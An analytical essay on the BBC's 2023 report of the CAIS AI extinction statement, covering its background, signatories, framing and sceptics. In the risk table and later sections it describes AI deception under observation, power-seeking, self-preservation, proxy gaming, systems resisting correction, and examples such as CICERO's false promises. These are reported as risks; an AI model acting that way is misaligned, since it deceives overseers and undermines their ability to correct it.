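# Chris Vallance's BBC report on the 2023 AI extinction statement

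## The statement and the two months before it

"Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn" is a BBC News article of 30 May 2023, attributed to the BBC technology reporter Chris Vallance. It covered a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published that day. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies. The BBC also quoted researchers who thought the fear was overblown, or a distraction from harm that AI was already doing.

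Many other outlets covered the statement, but the BBC report is still worth reading because it presented both the warning and the case against it to a general audience the day the statement came out, and because people are still having the same argument. When the report was published, the warnings had been building for about two months.

### The pause letter

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and called the pause letter in this report. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had just released GPT-4.

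The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every major developer. If the companies would not move quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, audits and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

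The signatories' reasons were as mixed as their demands. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and also about nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. The works cited in support include the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which deals with the harms of language models already in use. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than humans, is listed directly below it.

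Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and some researchers at DeepMind signed the letter, and the institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures. But Kevin Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, his New York Times article on the later statement, that few signatures came from the leading AI laboratories.

The BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* had already quoted both a supporter and a critic of the letter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had signed it, told BBC News that AI endangered democracy through disinformation, employment by displacing human skills, and education through plagiarism. He thought more advanced systems might pose a "more general threat to human control over our civilization". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accused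 the signatories of dwelling on speculative risks and ignoring people whom AI was already harming. The two disagreed less than the pairing suggested, because most of Russell's examples were near-term harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do or will soon do. Only his last example concerned loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues its own aims.

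The first version of the BBC's article had passages from the letter, a warning from an OpenAI blog post and a line from unnamed experts on the labour market. Neither that version nor a second one, about two hours later, named an academic on either side, so the BBC must have added Russell and Narayanan in a later revision. From the first version on, the article introduced the question about nonhuman minds with the phrase "more speculatively".

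### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in early May. He had done much of the early work on neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie systems such as ChatGPT. He wanted to speak more freely about the potential harms of AI, though he also told the BBC that he was 75 and it was time to retire.

In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton's reasoning started from a difference between brains and computers. A digital system can run as many copies that share the same weights (the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned). The copies can learn separately and share the results instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out. Hinton said this was how a chatbot could know far more than any single person. He judged that GPT-4 was still worse than people at reasoning,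 but he expected the gap to close quickly.

Hinton was more tentative about how this could go wrong. Asked about "bad actors", he described what he called a nightmare scenario, in which someone like Vladimir Putin might let robots set their own sub-goals, and the robots might settle on getting more power as a useful one. He gave this as an illustration and attached no probability to it.

Hinton did not want development to stop. He expected far more benefit than risk from AI in the shorter term, and he thought China would take a big lead if American laboratories stopped. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had signed the pause letter, citing an "unexpected acceleration" in AI systems. Two of the most prominent scientists in the field were therefore both alarmed but disagreed about a pause, the main remedy then proposed.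 The BBC ended the article with its own comparison of AI to a speeding train that might one day start building its own tracks.

The companies were talking to governments in the same weeks. Roose reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong" and asked for regulation. He favoured government licences for makers of the largest models, and with two colleagues he proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, the German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) says that he had threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI rules, before softening the threat.

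### Twenty-two words

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had founded it with Oliver Zhang about a year earlier, in 2022, to reduce large-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and building the field of AI safety. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, suggested making the statement a single sentence. The organisers first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major laboratories.

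The signatories' full statement was one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, preceded by a preamble more than twice as long. In the preamble, CAIS wrote that the statement was meant to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks, which people found hard to voice, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. That sense fits Roose's report that Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private. Hendrycks thought that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". People who voiced these worries did risk embarrassment.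 A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reminded readers that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before.

The sentence gives no probability or date, proposes no policy, and does not explain how AI might kill everyone. DW pointed out on the day that it also left open who should be responsible for reducing the risk. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, thought it well-intentioned but vague. He objected that it did not specify which scenario could end the lives of eight billion people, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office that supplies journalists with scientists' reactions.

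Mechanisms were available if anyone wanted one. Earlier in May CAIS had published a summary of Bengio's thinking, which DW retold in its coverage. Bengio saw four ways in which an AI system might come to pursue goals that clash with human interests:

- a malicious person gives it a harmful instruction;
- its designers specify a goal badly, and it acts on the mistake;
- it adopts sub-goals that help with a legitimate task but at too great a cost;
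- something like evolutionary pressure favours systems that protect themselves and their kind.

In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the staff also backed legal liability for AI developers, a proposal from the AI Now Institute, which focuses on present-day harms. They listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as other risks, besides extinction, that needed attention.

CAIS left all this out deliberately. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. A commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that every further claim gives someone whose signature you want another reason to refuse.

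Bengio, Hinton and Altman all signed the statement, but they disagreed about policy. Bengio had asked for a pause, and he also wanted to forbid AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing goals and taking actions in the real world. Hinton opposed stopping AI development. Altman wanted licences and an international agency, and OpenAI had already released plugins that let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases, which was roughly what Bengio wanted to forbid. The three could all sign a sentence about priorities, but they could not have all signed a document as detailed as the pause letter.

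It was harder to say what a signature meant, because "alongside" can mean either that AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war or that the danger is of the same size. CAIS leaned towards the second reading. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", a comparison of size that the signed statement did not strictly make, and Hendrycks compared the moment to the period before the atomic bomb.

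At least one signatory had read the statement the other way. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard, wrote in a blog post of 1 June, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had taken the statement to mean that AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines, including the BBC's, surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than the comparisons, and added that he should learn not to sign group statements. Nobody polled the other signatories, so it is unknown how many shared his reading. But his case shows that the list is not a count of experts who expected, or even seriously feared, human extinction.

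### Who signed, and who did not

Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement at release. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with Altman in the second group. The table divides the signatories further. It draws on the press release and the longer list on the CAIS site in 2024, so a few of these people may have signed after the first day.

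| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI) |
| Executives at larger technology firms | Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), James Manyika (Google) |
| Authors of standard AI textbooks | Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Barto |
| Scientists behind well-known systems | David Silver (the Go program AlphaGo), Ilya Sutskever (the GPT models) |
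| Researchers in China | Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua University), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| Nuclear, disease and climate specialists | Allison Macfarlane (former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission), Stephen Luby (infectious diseases, Stanford), Alan Robock (climate science, Rutgers) |
| Philosophers | David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, Peter Singer |
| Politicians | Ted Lieu (US House of Representatives), Kersti Kaljulaid (former president of Estonia) |
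| Other public figures | Bill Gates, the podcaster Sam Harris, the musician Grimes |

The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil. In its press release, CAIS counted three Turing Award winners: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. A fourth, Joseph Sifakis, who won in 2007, is also on the list.

The Center for AI Safety verified signatures by email or through personal contact, which was slow. One commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction* complained that new names had stopped appearing before the public launch, and that this was the second such campaign to have trouble accepting and checking signatures. Someone helping the organisers replied that new names had gone up since the launch and that a team was working through the rest.

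After naming the companies whose executives had signed, CAIS added in its press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Meta, the owner of Facebook, was then among the largest AI developers. By 2024 the list included Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, but not LeCun, who led the company's AI research when the statement was published. LeCun was the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, so only two of the three men often called the godfathers of AI in newspapers had signed. On LessWrong, another commenter thought the most important missing name was Andrew Ng, from whom many people had learned machine learning.

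## What the BBC reported on 30 May 2023

The finished text of the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* is 834 words long, excluding headings and captions. It opens with a photograph of a protester outside a London event where Altman spoke. The first sentence restates the headline and adds that the experts include the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The BBC then quotes the statement in full and immediately follows it with a one-line paragraph: "But others say the fears are overblown."

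Vallance then names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as supporters of the statement and lists four disaster scenarios from the CAIS website. Someone might use drug-discovery tools to build chemical weapons. AI-generated misinformation might destabilise society. AI might give so much power to so few people that regimes could enforce "narrow values" through surveillance and censorship. Or people might come to depend on machines as the humans in the film *Wall-E* do, which CAIS called "enfeeblement".

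The BBC then named Hinton and Bengio as supporters too. It mentioned that they share the Turing Award with LeCun, the first sceptic it named. LeCun had tweeted that AI researchers mostly greeted these "prophecies of doom" by face palming. The BBC also included a remark Narayanan had made to it earlier. Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, was more worried about unfair automated decisions, misinformation and inequality. In response to the sceptics, Hendrycks told the BBC that present concerns and future risks were not in conflict.

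The rest of the BBC report recalled the pause letter and its question about nonhuman minds, then turned to OpenAI's idea of an international regulator. OpenAI had written that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, or machines far more capable than humans. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The BBC said the proposal would regulate AI in a similar way to nuclear energy, whereas Roose described the agency as one that seeks to control nuclear weapons. The BBC's description is probably closer to what OpenAI wanted, which was a watchdog over an industry that would keep operating.

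The article ends with comments from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. He first said that AI had recently helped paralysed people to walk and researchers to discover antibiotics. He acknowledged that reports of existential risks "like pandemics or nuclear wars" would concern people, and assured them that ministers were "looking very carefully at this". He had already discussed AI with other leaders at the G7 summit and planned to raise it again in the United States.

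Sunak also mentioned that he had met the heads of major AI companies the week before. The magazine Dazed dates that meeting to 24 May and lists the companies as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Afterwards, Sunak and the executives said in a joint statement that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The BBC did not point out that Sunak was reassuring the public about a danger he had acknowledged six days earlier, alongside the companies whose heads had now signed the CAIS statement.

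### How the article grew

Much of this was missing when the BBC first published the article. Copies on other websites preserve earlier versions, but they are useful only as evidence of revision, since the people who reposted the text sometimes edited it too. The shortest, a blog's copy of *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, is about 320 words long. It includes the warning, the signatories, LeCun, Narayanan and the pause letter, but not the scenarios, Renieris, Hendrycks or Sunak. A reprint dated 31 May has the same gaps but includes the paragraph about the atomic energy agency.

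The gaps are very likely the BBC's own, because the reprint seems to be a copy of the whole page. Both copies misspell LeCun as "LeCunn", which the BBC later corrected, and the reprint even includes the notice asking readers to accept Twitter's cookies before an embedded tweet will load. The four scenarios appear in another blog's copy of 31 May, and Renieris and Hendrycks appear in a copy on the website of the broadcaster TVC News. There is still good reason for caution, because the editor of a version reposted on 2 June removed every named sceptic but kept Hendrycks's reply to them, which still starts with "But".

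The table compares the shortest text with the finished one. The category for supporters' words includes the opening, the statement, the scenarios and Hendrycks's remarks. The background category covers the Turing Award, the pause letter and the nuclear comparisons.

| Words given to | Shortest text | Finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 114 (36%) | 235 (28%) |
| Sceptics | 95 (30%) | 251 (30%) |
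| Government | 0 | 188 (23%) |
| Background | 111 (35%) | 160 (19%) |

As the article more than doubled in length, the sceptics kept their share of it and the supporters lost some of theirs to Sunak. The two sides' shares of the finished article are nearly equal, but the sceptics' case is much better argued. Renieris alone has 139 words, more than half of her side's total. No signatory explains in the article why AI might kill everyone. Hendrycks is the only individual supporter the BBC quoted on the new statement, and his two sentences are about how present and future harms relate.

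A word count ignores position, however, and the supporters had the headline.

### The headline, the number and the nuclear comparison

Researchers who study news use "framing" to mean the choices of headline, order, comparison and sources that shape how readers understand a claim. The BBC's headline shifted the emphasis from the signatories' call to prioritise a risk to a prediction about what AI could do. The headline was not false, since people seldom ask for action on a risk they think is zero, and "could" is a weak claim. The Guardian kept the original sense in a headline only three words longer, *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023), which is nearly a paraphrase of the statement.

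CAIS could hardly complain. The Center for AI Safety had opened the headline of its own press release with "Top AI Scientists Warn".

Further down, however, the BBC used the language of someone who doubts the threat. It wrote, in its own voice, that coverage of the "supposed" existential threat had "snowballed" since March, and it put "existential" in quotation marks. Someone who read only the headline could have come away with quite a different idea of the BBC's position than someone who read to the end.

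The BBC also made the number of signatories sound low. It wrote that "dozens" had supported the statement and never changed the word, although Roose reported more than 350 that day. A copy of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page from the afternoon of 31 May has about 375 names. *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction*, a PA news agency story in The Independent, also referred to "dozens of experts", while the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI raises risk of extinction, experts say* referred to "hundreds of leading figures". CAIS was still checking signatures, so the British reporters may have worked from an early and shorter list. Most readers will have pictured fewer than a hundred people, though "dozens" is technically accurate for 375.

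The BBC wrote that the statement "compares the risk" to that of nuclear war. The signed sentence does not strictly make that comparison, but the organisers had made it in their press release, and many others followed. Business Insider's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (Gendron, 2023) attributed the comparison to the company heads.

The statement mentions both pandemics and nuclear war, but CAIS's headline and Business Insider left out pandemics, and the BBC did not repeat them in its sentence about the comparison. The world had just been through a pandemic that killed millions without coming close to ending the species, and Schneier, who signed without believing in extinction, had measured the risk against pandemics. His modest reading of the statement is much harder to find when nuclear war is the only comparison.

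### Four risks out of eight

The BBC left out half of CAIS's list, which had more serious consequences. The CAIS website had eight scenarios, and the BBC introduced four of them as "a number of" possibilities from the site without mentioning that there were others.

DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* preserves an undated copy of the list. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a paper by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, lists the same eight hazards under slightly different names. Two phrases that the BBC quoted from the website, about collective decision-making and oppressive censorship, appear in the paper word for word. The table's explanations come from both sources.

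| Risk | What could go wrong | In the BBC report? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | People use AI for destruction, for instance to design chemical weapons | Yes |
| Misinformation | Persuasive AI-made content leaves a society unable to make decisions together | Yes |
| Proxy gaming | A system pursues an easily measured stand-in for what people want, such as clicks, at the expense of the real thing | No |
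| Enfeeblement | People hand over so much to machines that they can no longer manage without them | Yes |
| Value lock-in | A small group with very capable systems imposes its values on everyone else | Yes |
| Emergent goals | A system develops abilities or aims, such as self-preservation, that its designers did not foresee | No |
| Deception | A system behaves well under observation and differently once nobody can stop it | No |
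| Power-seeking | A system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal | No |

The four risks that the BBC left out all involve a system pursuing something its makers did not intend, so they are the closest to loss of control. They also overlap with the routes to danger that Bengio had described earlier that month. In the 2022 paper, enfeeblement, which the BBC did include, also leaves humans with less control over the future, but there people give control away rather than lose it to a system that opposes or bypasses them.

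*Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), published in the Los Angeles Times on the same day as the BBC report, confirms that the website already had eight categories, including loss of control. It gives four examples. Three are much like the BBC's, and the fourth is "synthetic minds evolving past the point where humans can control them".

The BBC's reasons are unknown, but the choice is understandable because most readers can picture a chemical weapon or a censor without help, whereas "proxy gaming" takes a paragraph to explain. As a result, the BBC put extinction in the headline but mostly described things that would not cause it, such as misinformation and censorship, which are terrible but survivable.

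Cristianini, the Bath professor who had found the statement well-intentioned but vague, thought the list of risks on the CAIS website was vague too. In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, an essay for The Conversation, he went through the categories and found that only weaponisation came close to a path to extinction. He thought even that needed more explanation, because the main example was chemical weapons, which are already banned. He pointed out that senators had twice asked Altman for his worst case and got only "significant harm to the world". He argued that extinction is a very specific event, so people who predict it owe the public a specific explanation. Without one, he thought, they create "a generic sense of alarm" and give people nothing to act on.

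He was right that the signatories had explained little. But he named only the BBC's four categories (weaponisation, manipulation of the news, people who can no longer govern themselves, and oppressive regimes) and covered the rest with "and so on". His objection is strongest against those four. He did not discuss deception or power-seeking, on which the argument that AI could cause extinction mostly depends.

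Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer at the University of Surrey, was misled even more. In comments that the Science Media Centre sent to journalists, he objected that headlines about extinction made people think of a Terminator-style takeover, when the document was really about people misusing AI. The signed sentence doesn't mention misuse. He must have been thinking of the website's list, but half of that list is about systems that escape human control.

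Hendrycks gave some details within the week. In an email to CBS, he described "numerous pathways", including bioweapons made with the help of AI (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*). The Center for AI Safety gave its full answer in June in a long paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Its *AI Safety Newsletter 11* presented the paper as a reply to the simple question of why AI is such a risk.

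The paper replaced the eight hazards with four sources of danger, which CAIS summarises on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* page:

- malicious use, in which people deliberately do harm with AI;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to hand over control too early;
- organisational risks, meaning accidents, leaks and thefts at the laboratories;
- rogue AIs, which pursue goals that people did not intend and resist correction.

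This partly meets Cristianini's demand. Engineered pandemics are now a central example alongside chemical weapons, and a pandemic, unlike a gas, could spread across the world. CAIS noted that the cost of synthesising genes was halving about every 15 months, and that in 2022 researchers had repurposed a medical AI system to generate 40,000 candidate chemical agents within hours. The explanation of enfeeblement now also includes a cause. A firm that keeps humans in charge loses to one that does not, so each firm gives up a little more control, until the economy depends too heavily on AI systems for anyone to switch them off.

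For rogue AIs, CAIS relied on small-scale examples. A program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle and collect points instead. CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, made false promises to its allies although Meta had trained it to be honest. These examples show that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but they are a long way from human extinction. The summary gives much more detail on how humans might lose control than on what would kill them afterwards. CAIS had moved from "extinction" in May to "catastrophic" in June, which fits the evidence better.

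### The same story in other newspapers

The BBC report mentioned disagreement earlier than its rivals did. In the New York Times, under the headline *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose opened with leaders who feared that the technology they were building might one day threaten humanity's existence. He mentioned sceptics only well into the article and didn't name them. But he made two points that the BBC report did not. He wrote that these executives were in the odd position of warning about a product that many of them were racing to build. He also wrote that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining" how the disaster would happen, which is a brief version of Cristianini's objection.

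The Daily Mail's coverage was the most lurid. Allen's article, *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’*, repeated those words in its opening sentence, and the line below the headline was "Threat ‘as bad as nuclear war’". Nobody the Mail quoted had said that, although Krueger came close by suggesting that future systems might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The Mail took three of its outside experts from the Science Media Centre's collection and left the two doubters, Mhairi Aitken and Mendez Maldonado, until the end. But unlike the BBC, it included a signatory's explanation of his views. Krueger argued that the world might soon pass a point after which nobody could stop dangerous AI from spreading, and that people should plan for machines smarter than they are.

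The Los Angeles Times began with experts who had come together "again" to worry about AI, and its tone was weary throughout. The paper questioned motives more than the science. It repeated technology writer Alex Kantrowitz's observation that CAIS's funding was opaque, and his suggestion that the publicity might be connected to the executives' calls for regulation. It added that social media companies had once asked for rules and then got a say when legislators wrote them. CAIS did not immediately reply to the paper's question about funding. The paper also quoted its own columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy" if you are someone like Altman.

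The headlines also described the people behind the warning differently. The New York Times called them "industry leaders" and a Los Angeles headline called them "AI leaders", while the BBC and the Guardian called them "experts". Both descriptions fit some of the signatories, but "experts" suggests people with knowledge and no stake in the matter. The BBC named the companies in its first sentence but never raised the possibility that they stood to gain from the warning. The closest it came was Renieris's complaint that AI developers had moved wealth and power from the public to a few private firms.

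Research on the wider coverage is not very precise. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI into themes. The headlines ran from January 2023 to May, the month of the statement, but covered AI in general. Horvathova studied British news about AI as an existential risk in a dissertation at the London School of Economics. She closely analysed the language of selected articles and argued that the media help to construct technological myths, drawing partly on science fiction. Her selection was small, so her study does not show how common such stories were.

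In a June 2023 blog post, Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham reported finding more than 2,000 English-language news articles about AI and existential risk since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Coverage began to rise around 2017, long before ChatGPT.

The best figures on what the media emphasised cover whole regions. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks accounted for 9.0% of European coverage of AI risks, the highest share of any region along with the Middle East, and 6.7% in North America. Societal risks received the most coverage, with 50.9% in North America. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared six countries, including Britain, and found that national media ranked the risks differently. If British newspapers resembled the European average, extinction was a minor theme in their reporting on the dangers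 of AI. That would count against the sceptics' common complaint that it was crowding out everything else, although the share of articles doesn't measure which ones people read or remembered.

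## The sceptics in the report and how their objections have fared

LeCun, Narayanan and Renieris made different objections, though the BBC quoted them as if they were making the same one. LeCun thought the danger was imaginary. Narayanan thought the AI of 2023 was too weak to cause such a disaster, and that talk of one drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Renieris worried more about that harm, and the BBC did not quote her on whether extinction was possible. On BBC television, Stephanie Hare, who researches the ethics of technology, objected that the people giving the warning were still building and selling the technology. Any of these objections could be right even if the others were wrong, and some have held up better than others.

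### LeCun and the face palm

The BBC neither dated LeCun's tweet nor gave his reasons for it. He gave them two weeks after the statement, at a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June 2023. According to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), he accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He called fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He said that any dangerous system would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a design they realised was unsafe.

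*Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that LeCun compared the debate to asking someone in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had invented yet. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable, and LeCun expected the same of AI. He also thought people were extrapolating from large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. He agreed that these were unsafe and hard to steer, but said developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years.

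The turbojet comparison is weaker than it looks. Engineers could learn from crashes because other people were still alive to investigate them, but an extinction would leave no one to investigate. The off switch also has a problem, which Kahn described in the same article. Meta had meant to share its LLaMA model only with selected researchers, but the whole model soon leaked online, and Meta could not switch off the copies.

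The tweet was a claim about what AI researchers think, and a survey from October 2023 provides evidence on that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Each respondent to the extinction questions saw one of three wordings, all asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% answered 10% or more. The median answer was 5% for two of the wordings and 10% for the one that specified humans failing to control advanced AI.

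Researchers who give extinction or something comparable a one-in-twenty chance are not dismissing it. But the same survey also gives LeCun some support, since about 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. LeCun may well have been right that his colleagues wince at the popular version of the fear, but that was poor evidence that they saw no danger, because a researcher can react that way and still think the risk is far from negligible.

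Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Only 15% of those invited responded, and "disempowerment" covers outcomes in which people survive. Grace and colleagues cited research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The percentages are therefore a bad guide to the size of the risk, but they do show that a large number of AI researchers did not rule it out.

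Newer surveys give different results, mostly because their questions differed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, about a tenth of those invited. It found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the power-seeking risk on the CAIS list, and 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas. They may have been less worried because they didn't know the arguments, or they may not have read the arguments because they thought they were silly.

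The largest survey is also the one most favourable to LeCun. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 4,260 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and in policy.

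However, the answers were widely scattered. Only 11% named malicious use, the most common worry. Bias, which the sceptics often give as an example of a real problem, got 4.5%, and another 4% named alignment and control, which was counted separately from existential risk. The question also asked for a top worry, and someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. The 3% and the 41% are therefore compatible. Both sets of answers predate the current models, so they don't show what researchers think at the end of 2026.

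LeCun has changed employers but still holds the same view. In November 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reported that he was planning to leave Meta to launch a start-up. By the following April he was executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes a lecture in which he still argued that language models are not the future of AI. In May he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, and said that doom stories were depressing high school students, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

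His prediction that language models would disappear has failed so far. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put Grace and colleagues' question to 241 models from 33 developers, all on sale through one commercial interface. (Their median answer was 10%, which is weak evidence about the risk, since they learned from what people had written.) The failure matters to his wider argument because he admitted in 2023 that language models were unsafe and might never have reliable guardrails, and his only reassurance was that they would disappear.

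### "Nowhere near capable enough"

Narayanan had said before the statement came out that "current AI" was "nowhere near capable enough" for disaster. That was a reasonable description of the systems of early 2023, and few signatories would have disputed it. But they were worried about systems later than GPT-4, so the important question was how quickly those would arrive.

AI capabilities have arrived faster than most researchers expected. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but it took only three. Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of those problems, in November 2026. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

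A system that can help prove a theorem cannot necessarily seize power or design a plague, so such results do not show that the disaster scenarios Narayanan dismissed are now realistic. But his claim that AI is "nowhere near" capable enough to cause them can no longer be taken for granted.

The BBC quoted an earlier remark by Narayanan that depended on AI staying weak. He had better arguments, and on the same day as the BBC report he published one that did not depend on this. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied directly to the statement and argued that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it and not from the technology itself.

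His 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, "AI as Normal Technology", goes further in the same direction. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and institutions learned to use them. They expect the same delay with AI even if the models improve quickly, and they think it leaves time to adapt. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that people must learn to contain.

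Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, which summarises Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, says they want policymakers to deal with particular threats, such as cyberattacks and synthetic viruses. They often prefer strengthening defences outside the AI system to limiting what the models can do. For example, governments could regulate the laboratories that synthesise viruses, or require power plants to stay disconnected from the internet.

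This position is much stronger than the one the BBC quoted, because better models don't refute it. It is most convincing for human attackers who need a laboratory or access to a power plant, and less so for the loss-of-control scenarios that the BBC left out, where the system itself might look for anything the defenders had overlooked. The argument also depends on institutions building their defences before they need them.

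Critics doubt that there will be time. In 2026 a Substack writer, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggested that the essay was popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and called for urgent work on governance and alignment. O'Donovan and colleagues, on the other side, borrowed the word "normal" to describe how AI researchers see their field. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, which is not something people usually say about a normal technology. (The survey left the term undefined.)

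### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Narayanan also said that disaster scenarios had "distracted attention away from the near-term harms of AI". The BBC attributed the same view to "many other experts" and then quoted Renieris, though she did not quite say this. She worried about unfair automated decisions partly because the people they hurt would find them "inscrutable and incontestable". She added that AI tools "free ride" on human writing, art and music.

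Renieris's complaint holds whether or not talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, made a similar point in comments to the Science Media Centre, citing inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Unlike Renieris in the BBC report, he also said outright that there was no existential threat.

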